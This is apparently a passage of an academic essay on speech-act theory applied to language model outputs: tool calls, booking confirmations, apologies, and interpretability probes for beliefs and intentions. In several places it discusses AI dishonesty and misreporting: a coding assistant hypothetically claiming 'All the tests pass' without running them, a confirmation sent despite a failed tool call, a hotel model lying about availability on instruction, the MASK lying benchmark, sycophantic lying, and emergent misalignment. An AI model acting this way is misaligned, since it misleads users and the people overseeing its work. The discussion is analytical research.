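Models that carry out tasks in several steps often announce what they will do next. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix an error, and it writes, "I will now run the tests." The assistant can run the tests itself a few seconds later, so the objections about memory and means hardly apply.

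Whether this line is a commissive depends largely on what the programmer asked for. If she wrote "Run the tests before you change anything", the assistant accepts her request with this line, and she can complain if it doesn't run them. If she left the method to the assistant, the line only tells her its plan. The assistant might then discover that the tests need a database and set that up first, and she would have no more reason to complain than if a colleague had changed plans in the same way. If the assistant skips the tests and writes "All the tests pass", that sentence is a false assertive, or at best a lucky guess, whether or not the first line was a commissive.

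The announcement may also help cause the test run, since it is now part of the text that the model continues, and a call to the testing program is a likely continuation. In this respect the line resembles the shopper's list. But a forecast can also cause what it predicts and still have the ↓ direction. If a newspaper predicts a petrol shortage, for example, drivers may cause one by rushing to fill their tanks.

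Engineers had to choose between these readings long before language models. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities, wrote standards for messages between programs. One of them, FIPA (2002), covers a message called "agree", with which a program accepts another program's request. It has this definition:

agree(j, ⟨i, act⟩, φ) ≡ inform(j, Iᵢ Done(⟨i, act⟩, φ))

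Here i is the sender, j is the receiver, φ is a condition for acting, and I stands for intending. Program i agrees to do something by *informing* j that it intends to do it once φ holds. The sender must believe that it has this intention, and must not believe that the receiver already has a view about whether it has it. The message is meant to make the receiver believe that the sender has the intention.

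This makes "agree" an assertive about the sender's own intention. In FIPA's example, a program agrees to deliver a box. If it intends to deliver the box when it sends the message but later drops the plan, its message was true, but a promise to deliver the box would have been broken. If it has no such intention when it sends the message but forms one an hour later and delivers the box, its message was false, but a promise would have been kept. FIPA builds its other messages from "inform", "request", "confirm" and "disconfirm", none of which is a commissive.

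### From intentions to commitments

FIPA's standard continued work from the 1990s on agent communication languages, which were meant to let programs from different makers work together. An earlier language, KQML, also explained messages in terms of the programs' internal states. For example, a program that told another program a fact was reporting that its own store of knowledge contained that fact.

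The computer scientist Munindar Singh criticised this approach in the late 1990s. He objected that there is no uniform way to determine what programs believe or intend when different people build them differently. He proposed defining messages by social commitments instead.

Suppose a travel company's software asks a hotel's software to hold a room until six. The hotel's software replies "agree", and the hotel sells the room at four. To show that the message was false under FIPA's definition, the travel company must show that the hotel's software did not intend to hold the room when it replied. The company can't see the code, and even if it could, it might be unclear which part counts as an intention. If "agree" creates a commitment to hold the room, the message and the time of the sale are enough to show that the hotel broke it.

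*Communication languages for multiagent systems* takes a similar approach. It redefines an existing library of messages in terms of the programs' social state instead of their mental states. This restores the difference between promising to do something and reporting an intention to do it. But the approach doesn't specify who must compensate for a broken commitment. A program has no money to refund, so in practice the travel company would seek compensation from the hotel.

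Two recent protocols don't settle the dispute between Singh and FIPA, because neither defines a message by what the sender believes or by what it owes the receiver. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects models to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent connects agents to one another. Both specify the form of requests and results, and Agent2Agent also gives each task a status, such as "working", "completed" or "failed". "Completed" is false if the task isn't finished, but a company that wants compensation for an abandoned task has to rely on a contract or the general law.

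### The tool call as an order or an action

The tool call (7) is satisfied if the software books a double room for 12 May. It can fail because the model writes the date in a format that the software rejects, because the hotel is full, or because a programming error puts the booking on the 13th. If the model writes "13 May" and the software books that date, the call is satisfied but the guest's request isn't. The hotel is then accountable to the guest for what the model wrote.

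One could read (7) as an order to the software. As a precedent, FIPA (2000) defines a "request" message and illustrates it with one program asking another to open a file called "db.txt". The sender must believe that the receiver would be the one to perform the action, and must not believe that the receiver already intends to. The desired effect is that the receiver performs the action. A tool call looks very similar, apart from the conditions on the sender's beliefs.

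One could also read (7) as a plain action. When a receptionist types a date into the booking program and presses Enter, he books a room. We wouldn't normally say he orders the program to book it. He can still fail, for instance by pressing the wrong key, so the fact that (7) can fail doesn't show that it is an order.

The better reading depends on what receives the call. FIPA notes that a program is free to ignore a request to stop what it is doing. The hotel's booking function can only book the room or return an error, which makes (7) more like the receptionist's typing. If the hotel changed the software so that a member of staff had to approve each call, the same text would be a request, because the staff member could refuse it. The same may be true if the call goes to another model that decides which requests to carry out. In every case, the booking has to match the call, so (7) has the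 ↑ direction whether or not we count it as a speech act.

### Asking and advising the guest

Models also produce requests. If the assistant writes "Please enter your arrival time", the guest has to act. She is the only one at fault if she leaves the box empty and nobody is at the desk when she arrives.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel discuss a medical app that tells a user, "Seek out therapy immediately." They hold that we should judge such advice by whether the action would serve the user's ends and whether she has reason to pursue them. Suppose the hotel's assistant tells a guest to take the 10.15 train, and she does, but the train doesn't stop in the hotel's town. The directive is satisfied because she took the train, but her complaint is that the advice falsely implied it would get her there. The hotel is responsible for that, just as it would be for a wrong price.

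### "Your booking is confirmed"

When a human receptionist says "Your booking is confirmed" (8), whether he is making a report or a declaration depends on the hotel's rules. The same is true of the model. It can report that (7) has created a booking without any special authority, but (8) is a declaration only if the model's output counts as coming from someone entitled to confirm bookings.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think chatbots should avoid declarations in most contexts because they usually lack the authority to make them. They compare this with declaring war on France, which has no effect when most people do it. But this authority comes from an institution's rules, so a hotel that uses a chatbot can supply it. The manager could write into the hotel's terms, "Your booking is confirmed when our assistant tells you so." The hotel would then be making the declaration through the model, which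 wouldn't have to understand its position, just as a machine in a car park can issue a valid ticket without understanding parking.

The Hangzhou case lacked this kind of arrangement. According to the news site Sixth Tone, the court said the developer had not authorised the system to express intent on its behalf.

A person has apparent authority when a business leads outsiders to believe that the person can act for it, even if it has privately told that person otherwise. Outsiders rarely see a business's internal rules, so they have to judge by appearances. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law journal article, applies this concept to customer-service chatbots and argues that a business should honor what its chatbot tells customers. It cites a forum post from February 2026 about a chatbot that made up an 80% discount, after which the customer placed an order for more than £8,000.

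A customer can't reasonably rely on such an offer if the price is obviously a mistake. Guests expect the Harbour Hotel's assistant to confirm offers like a double room for 140 euros. If it confirmed the best suite for one euro, a guest would have reason to check with the desk.

Suppose the tool call returns an error, but the model writes (8) anyway. As when the receptionist forgot to write down the booking, the hotel owes the guest either a correction or a room, depending on its rule. If (8) was only a report, the hotel may also owe her compensation for relying on it.

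A general-purpose chatbot with no connection to the hotel could produce the same sentence. It would have no authority to confirm anything, so the guest would have no booking. She would also have no grounds for complaint against the Harbour Hotel, which played no part in the conversation. Any responsibility for misinforming her would lie with the company behind the chatbot.

The hotel can avoid much of this trouble by having the booking software write the confirmation from its own records. The sentence would then appear only after the software had entered a booking.

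### "Sorry for the wait"

"Sorry for the wait" (9) has no direction of fit, so nobody has to act for it to be satisfied. But an apology expresses regret, and it is unclear whose regret a model's apology would express.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are wary of expressives from language models for this reason. Their example is a chatbot that outputs "I'm so angry right now." They say that expressives aim to reflect the speaker's state of mind, so we could assess this one only if we first accepted that the chatbot can have such states. If it can't, taking the sentence as an expression of anger is a category error.

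This argument works better for their example than for (9). "I'm so angry right now" is naturally read as an assertive that describes the speaker and is false if the speaker isn't angry. An apology doesn't describe the speaker's regret, and a receptionist who doesn't care about the wait can still apologise for it. Organisations can apologise too. When a station loudspeaker plays "We apologise for the delay", passengers take it as the railway's apology, without supposing that anyone in particular feels sorry. A guest can take (9) as the hotel's apology in the same way.

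Other expressives are harder to transfer to an organisation. Suppose the guest mentions she is travelling to a funeral and the model writes, "I'm so sorry for your loss." The hotel has nothing to apologise for, and sympathy seems to need someone who feels it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make an exception that could cover some of these cases. They think a therapy chatbot may be justified in writing "I'm sorry to hear that" if this improves the patient's well-being and there is openness about the nature of the interaction. The exception doesn't require the chatbot to feel sorry. They also worry that expressives encourage people to attribute mental states to chatbots. That worry applies to (9) even if the apology is the hotel's, and is a reason to prefer "We're sorry for the wait" to "I feel terrible about the wait".

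Some later work does not share this caution about treating outputs as expressives. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* cites Kasirzadeh and Gabriel without replying to them directly, and finds harmful outputs in all five of Searle's classes, including some demeaning outputs that it counts as expressives. On this approach, if the hotel's assistant insulted a guest, the output could demean her whether or not the model felt contempt. The two positions are compatible, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mainly ask which sentences a chatbot should produce. A developer who follows their advice still needs a way to classify the expressives the model produces anyway.

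## Whether the model's internal states supply the direction of fit

When a receptionist says "A double room costs 140 euros including tax" (5), he normally believes it. On Searle's 1983 account, his sentence has to match the price list because it expresses that belief. A model's internal states can give its output a direction of fit in the same way only if three conditions hold. The model must have states that themselves have a direction of fit, as beliefs and intentions do. These states must help produce the output, and the output must express them. Expressing a state takes more than being caused by it. For example, hunger can make a guest's stomach rumble, but the rumble doesn't express a desire for food in the way that a request for breakfast does.

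If the model fails one of these conditions, (5) may still have the ↓ direction. Lies and thermometer readings have that direction without a belief behind them. We can use the conditions only to decide whether the model's states are a source of that direction, perhaps alongside the hotel's use of the model.

We can find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by offering her a choice between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model can't receive the dollar, and that it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. But researchers can read and change every number a model computes while it runs, which nobody can do with a person's brain.

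Herrmann and Levinstein also answer the objection that a program trained to predict text can't have beliefs. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, and people came to track the truth about some things as a by-product. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

### A direction that tracks truth

A model processes text in many successive stages, called layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. We can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A probe is a small separate program that predicts something from the activations, such as whether the sentence the model has just processed is true.

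Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built probes for Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They gave the models simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and recorded the activations at the end of each sentence. For their simplest probe, they averaged the activations for the true statements (μ⁺) and for the false ones (μ⁻), and subtracted one average from the other:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

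The result, θ, is a direction in the space, pointing from the false statements towards the true ones. The probe classifies a new statement by how far its activations lie along θ. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers distinguished correct Spanish translations from incorrect ones with over 95% accuracy. The probes were detecting more than how probable the text was, since a probable statement can be false. For example, the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false.

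Marks and Tegmark then changed the activations. They asked a model to label statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" as TRUE or FALSE. While it processed a false statement, they added θ to its activations, and while it processed a true one, they subtracted θ. Let d be the probability of the answer TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. For false statements, they measured the effect as

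effect = (d after adding θ − d for false statements) ÷ (d for true statements − d for false statements)

An effect of 0 means that adding θ changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. Suppose d is normally −0.60 for false statements and 0.80 for true ones, and adding θ raises d for false statements to 0.59. The effect is then 1.19 ÷ 1.40, or 0.85. Marks and Tegmark found an effect of 0.85 in the middle-sized model when they took θ from statements about cities and their negations. Subtracting θ from true statements had an effect of 0.97.

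However, in the same model, a direction that separated likely text from unlikely text also had an effect of 0.70, although it was poor at identifying true statements. Marks and Tegmark think the effect may occur because true translations are also much more probable than false ones. They also used only uncontroversial statements, so they can't distinguish a state that tracks truth from one that tracks common belief.

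A state can track something without having a direction of fit. The number of rings in a tree tracks its age, but a tree that fails to grow a ring one year hasn't made a mistake. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss a proposal by Harding, who says that activations represent something only if they carry information about it, the model uses them accordingly, and they could *misrepresent* it. Marks and Tegmark's intervention provides some evidence for all three conditions. When they added θ for a false statement, the model was in the state that normally goes with a true one, and it answered as if the statement were true. It is natural to say that the state was wrong about the statement, as we would expect of a state that is supposed to match the world.

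But this state was about a sentence the model had been given, and it affected a label. To be the source of (5), a state of this kind would have to affect which price the model writes. It isn't obvious that such a state does, since the model could copy "140" from the system prompt.

### What it would take to be a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for counting an internal state as a belief:

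- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it is logically consistent, and rewording a sentence doesn't change it.
- **Uniformity:** it takes the same form across subjects, so that a probe built on sentences about cities also works for sentences about plants.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in deciding what to output.

The more fully a state meets each criterion, the more useful it is to call it a belief, but no single criterion is enough. An earlier probe by Azaria and Mitchell was over 80% accurate on common facts, but its accuracy fell to 40–60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not".

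Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) investigated this failure in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* by building a probe at every layer of four small models. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the probes for sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from the fourth layer. But between the fourth and tenth layers, they got negated sentences backwards, rating the true ones as false. In the middle layers, they worked for both affirmative and negated sentences. Probes could detect the truth of arithmetical statements, and of statements that required counting cities in a list, only in later layers. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the truth direction.

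This is evidence against a single truth direction that works everywhere. Herrmann and Levinstein could accept it, because they regard uniformity as a practical requirement that better methods may make easier to meet. The evidence also matters more for measuring beliefs than for their direction of fit. If a receptionist's brain stored beliefs about prices differently from beliefs about trains, his beliefs about prices would still have to match the prices.

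Whether the model uses these states matters more, because it is close to our second condition. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models have both general truth directions and directions specific to one domain. The general ones detect truth well, but changing the specific ones affects the model's behavior more. One explanation the paper offers is that a general direction is a blend of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output.

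A probe can read the truth perfectly from a state that has no demonstrated effect on the model's answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes such a probe for a task in which a model faced either an "ally" or a "rival". Small pushes along the probe's direction didn't make the model answer rivals truthfully more often. In one of these tests, the model never answered rivals truthfully without the push, so the test could only have detected an increase. The result shows that reading a state accurately doesn't establish that the model uses it, though it doesn't prove that the model ignores it.

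There is a reasonable case, then, that some models have states with something like a belief's direction of fit for simple facts, but a weaker case that these states produce ordinary statements like (5).

### Do function vectors have to match anything?

A promise expresses an intention, so (6), "I will hold the room until six", needs a different kind of state. The best candidates come from research on how models pick up a task from examples. If a prompt lists "hot, cold" and "tall, short" and then gives "early", a model will probably continue with "late".

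Todd and colleagues reported in 2023 that models have compact internal states, which they call function vectors, for tasks such as finding a word's opposite, naming a country's capital or translating into Spanish. Researchers can change these vectors to make a model start or stop performing the task in many different texts. Hendel and colleagues described similar states, called task vectors, in the same year. In their account, the model condenses the examples in a prompt into one vector, which then guides how it handles the next item.

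Williams and Bayne say that function vectors appear to have a world-to-mind direction of fit, the counterpart of ↑ for mental states. They suggest that these vectors may play part of the role that an intention plays in guiding action. They see this as a reason not to dismiss the possibility that models have intentions, but they don't claim that models fully have them.

The experiments show that function vectors cause models to perform tasks, but a cause needn't be something the world is supposed to match. Wine may cause a guest to sing, but if she stays quiet, she hasn't failed to match anything. A thermostat set to 21 degrees is different because it compares the room's temperature with the setting and keeps the heating on until they match.

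Suppose a researcher adds the vector for translating into Spanish while the hotel's model is answering a guest who reads only English. If the answer comes out in Spanish, it matches the vector, but the guest can't read it. If the vector is too weak and the answer is in English, she has what she needs. So her request, not the vector, determines what counts as a right answer for her.

A defender of Williams and Bayne could reply that people's intentions don't always set the standard by which others judge their actions either. A receptionist who intends to give a rude guest the noisiest room, but hands her the key to a quiet one by mistake, has treated her well but failed to do what he intended. The vector might set a similarly private standard. But we say the receptionist failed partly because of what he would do if he noticed the mistake, such as look for an excuse to swap the keys. Williams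 and Bayne don't report any similar tendency to correct mistakes in the case of function vectors.

Evidence of that sort would strengthen their case. Suppose the model writes (6), and the tool call that should hold the room returns an error. Researchers might find a state that was already present when the model wrote (6), persists after the error, leads the model to try another way of holding the room, and disappears once the room is held. Removing the state should stop these attempts but leave the model able to hold a room when asked. A second attempt alone would be weak evidence, because the error message is now part of the text and trying again is a likely continuation.

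We would have good reason to call a state that passed this test an intention to hold the room. If it helped produce the words of (6), it would also meet the second condition.

### Knowing what the user wants

Models also have states that concern the intentions of the people who write to them. Kwon (2026), in the July preprint *They Infer What You Meant*, studied people who share something they have made. Some are proud of it and want the model to recognise their achievement, while others want to hear its flaws. Both kinds of message end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now", and differ only in the sentence before them.

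Kwon used 60 objects and eight pairs of wordings, and read the activations just before the model began to reply. Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of wordings and tested it on the eighth. It was 100% accurate in all six models, while a program that used only which words occurred got 48%, about chance. When the sender only hinted at a wish, for example by calling the object a birthday present for his mother or saying it was going in his portfolio, the probe still got between 87% and 95%. The word-based program rose to 65% on these messages, so they were a less clean test.

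The models didn't always act on this information. The table shows how often their replies to senders who wanted recognition contained no unsolicited feedback. For the last column, Kwon shifted the activations in the direction associated with wanting recognition.

| Model | Normally | After the push |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 82% | 90% |
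| Mistral 7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The failure was clear in the first three models. The other three already mostly respected the sender's wish, and the push made no clear difference to them. All six models are also small, because outsiders can't read the activations of leading commercial systems.

In Qwen2.5 3B, the probe was already perfect at the 24th layer, but a push there hardly changed the replies, while a push at the 28th layer did change them. The model therefore carried the information for several layers before changing it made a difference, which is another reason not to infer from a successful probe that the model uses the information.

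The push also had the side effect of making the two smaller Qwen models less likely to give feedback to senders who had explicitly asked for it. The rates fell from 77% and 80% to 7% and 12%. Kwon argues that the direction is not just a switch for offering feedback, because it is nearly at right angles to the one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. If so, the push worked more like giving the model a false belief about what the sender wanted. For another pair of intentions, wanting support or wanting help, the probe worked fairly well, but pushing along its direction had no more effect than pushing in a random one.

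The state Kwon found is about a desire but isn't one itself. It is more like a belief, just as a report of an employer's request is still a report. If the state indicates that a sender wants praise when he wants criticism, the mistake is in the state rather than the sender.

This state also doesn't give the sender's message its ↑ direction. If a man wanted admiration for his birdhouse and got a list of improvements, he didn't get what he wanted, whether or not the model represented his wish.

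### When a false statement would be a lie

If a model's statements express its beliefs, it should also be able to state something it doesn't believe. The MASK benchmark (2025) tests for this by asking a model a question neutrally, asking it again under pressure to give a different answer, and comparing the answers.

Suppose the hotel's booking data show that room 12 is free, and the model answers accordingly when a guest asks. The manager then adds to the system prompt that the hotel wants to keep room 12 for a friend of the owner, and the model replies to the next guest, "We have no rooms left." To call this a lie, we have to assume that the first answer showed what the model believed, that it still believed this after the prompt changed, and that it was telling the guest something rather than playing a part. On most accounts of lying, we also have to assume that it intended to deceive her.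 The two answers alone don't establish any of this, since a model with no beliefs could also produce different answers to different prompts.

Probes can help with the second assumption. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) made models speak as historical figures and tested whether the internal states that track truth changed with the role. A model playing Darwin might claim, for example, that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Sturgeon et al. use "belief" as shorthand for what their probes and behavioural tests measure, and don't claim that models literally have beliefs.

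The study measured how far a false claim moved on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. It also inserted the claim into the model's earlier output, asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and counted how often the model still affirmed the claim. A third test asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, to check whether the model used it in reasoning. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

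| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 example answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer training on a character's outlook and self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model in the last row shows emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers changes a model's behaviour much more broadly. The researchers tested it on other false claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the others. Telling a model to play a character, without training it, also changed its statements far more than the probe's readings.

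So a model can speak fluently as Darwin while its internal states still represent his mistakes as false. After the lighter training, the model stood by 65% of the true claims that the historical figure would have accepted, compared with 14% of his false ones, so its tendency to back down isn't just the familiar habit of giving in to users.

The second row shows why one kind of test isn't enough. That model stood by its false claims about as often as the one in the third row, but the probe's reading moved less than half as far, so it looks as sincere as the other model in its behaviour but much less sincere by the probe. A probe that detects one kind of lie may also miss another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* finds that post-training makes a model's states for sycophantic lying (telling users falsehoods they would like to hear) less like its states for other kinds of truth and falsehood.

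When a model playing Darwin talks about the aether, its statement conflicts with the internal state that tracks truth, but it isn't lying to a user who asked it to play Darwin. When the hotel's model falsely tells a guest that there are no rooms left, the same conflict may exist inside it, and the guest has been misled. The difference is that somebody offered the guest the statement as information. If that decides whether a false statement is a lie or a performance, even a better probe couldn't settle the question by detecting a mismatch between the statement and an internal state alone.

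### Whose attitudes are they?

Even if a model's output expresses an attitude, that attitude may not be the model's. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that models represent the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever is likely to have written a text. On this view, a model that continues a physicist's letter represents what a physicist would believe, because this helps it predict her next sentence.

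Andreas illustrates the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia in which each article has a single author from one of three groups. The first group believes one set of propositions, the second believes another, and the third believes everything in both sets, contradictions included. He trained a small model on 10,000 such articles without author labels. Of the articles it then produced, 31% were consistent with the first group's beliefs and 33% with the second's, while only an author from the third group could have written the rest. A probe could identify the author's group from the model's activations with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the model in the average state for articles by the first group, 89% of what it produced came from that group's beliefs.

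These states meet versions of the first two conditions, because they represent an author's beliefs and help determine the text. But the model as a whole doesn't hold the first group's beliefs, since its next article may express the second group's. Andreas concludes that when people with incompatible beliefs wrote the training data, we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to encode any belief about a given proposition, and that only the authors it represents have beliefs.

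This was a toy model, and nothing in its training data favoured one author. Chatbots also go through post-training, which rewards one way of answering. Sturgeon and colleagues' results suggest that a larger model does keep track of what is true even while playing a role, since its truth-tracking states hardly changed when it spoke as Darwin. But this doesn't show that the states belong to the model rather than to a character. Marks and others (2026), whom Sturgeon and colleagues cite, hold that models constantly select whichever persona best suits the context. If they are right, the assistant is a persona too, and the probes may be measuring the assistant's beliefs.

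Sturgeon and colleagues also draw on the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2025 distinguished a model that merely plays a role from one that has realised it. The model with the longer character training may be partway between the two. Besides accepting more of the historical figure's mistakes, it denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. If a character is stable enough and affects enough of what a model does, there may be little reason to deny that the character's attitudes are the model's.

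Suppose the booking assistant is a character, and the model represents it as believing that a double room costs 140 euros. This belief could help produce (5) and be expressed by it. But the model could also represent a fictional assistant as having the same belief when it produces (5) as a line in a story. The character's belief is the same in both cases, so it can't explain why only the answer to a real guest has to match the price list.

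The model may well also represent whether it is telling a story or answering a question, since chatbots treat the two kinds of request differently. A defender of internal states could say that this further state determines whether an output is fiction or an assertion, but the state could be mistaken. Suppose a guest asks for a story about the hotel and then, in the same conversation, asks what a double room costs because she wants to book one. The model treats the question as part of the story and invents a price of 140 euros, when the real price is 150. Although the model represents its answer as fiction, the guest asked the hotel's booking assistant for a price, so the hotel still has to correct the one she got.
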